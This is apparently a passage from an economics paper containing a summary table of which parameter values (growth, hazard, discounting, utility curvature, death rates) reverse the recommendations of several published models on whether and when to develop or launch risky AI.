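The final table shows what reverses each model's recommendation. It assumes a one-time risk of 10% unless a row gives another risk. In models with a launch date, it also assumes safety progress of 10% a year. The word "options" marks models whose recommendation also changes when society has more choices. For example, Growiec and Prettner's planner would never develop an AI with a 10% risk. If the risk fell by 10% for each year of waiting, then after about 37 years developing the AI would become better than never developing it.

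| Model and case | Recommendation | Decisive assumption or pair | Published value that reverses it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first model; 1% annual hazard, γ = 2 | Use AI for 4.5 years | Growth with AI, or the annual hazard | 5% growth (Moll and Imas) or a 2% hazard: never start | Growth or hazard |
| The same model with 2% ordinary growth and 5% discounting | Never start | Growth with AI, or curvature | 30% growth: use AI for 3.6 years; γ = 1.01: 15 years | Growth or utility; options |
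| Jones, second model; 10% growth only, γ = 2 | Never adopt | Length of life, or curvature | Halved death rate or γ = 1: adopt | Growth or utility; options |
| Jones, spending model with consistent units; 1% risk | Spend nothing | Initial risk | 5% risk: spend 8.3% of GDP a year | Hazard |
| Bostrom, launch or never | Launch | Death rates and discounting together | **No single value.** Jones's death rates with 5% discounting lower the cutoff to 8%: never launch | Growth, baseline and utility |
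| Bostrom, basic launch-date model | Launch now | Death rates, or whose welfare counts | Jones's death rates: wait 8 years; only humanity's survival counts (Binder): wait 22 years | Growth and baseline, or utility |
| Binder; 0.1% background hazard | Wait 22 years | Safety progress, or whose welfare counts | Progress of 0.1% a year, or only existing people count: launch now | Hazard or utility |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Keep technology growing for long-run safety | Curvature | γ = 1: speed no longer affects the chance of survival | Utility; options, if society can slow AI alone |
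| Growiec and Prettner; γ = 1.5 | Never develop the AI | Value of a year of life, or length of life | A value of 6, or a halved death rate: develop it | Utility or growth; options |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Delay adoption | Whether society can reverse adoption | Fully reversible use (Gans): adopt once the technology is more productive | Hazard |
| Gans; 35% chance of irreversible, non-existential harm | Limited use | Source of evidence | Time alone reveals harm (Acemoglu and Lensman): wait | Hazard |
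| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Cap the firm's scale and adjust the cap as evidence arrives | None, under the theorem's conditions | **None.** Other risk estimates change the level of the cap but not the rule | None |
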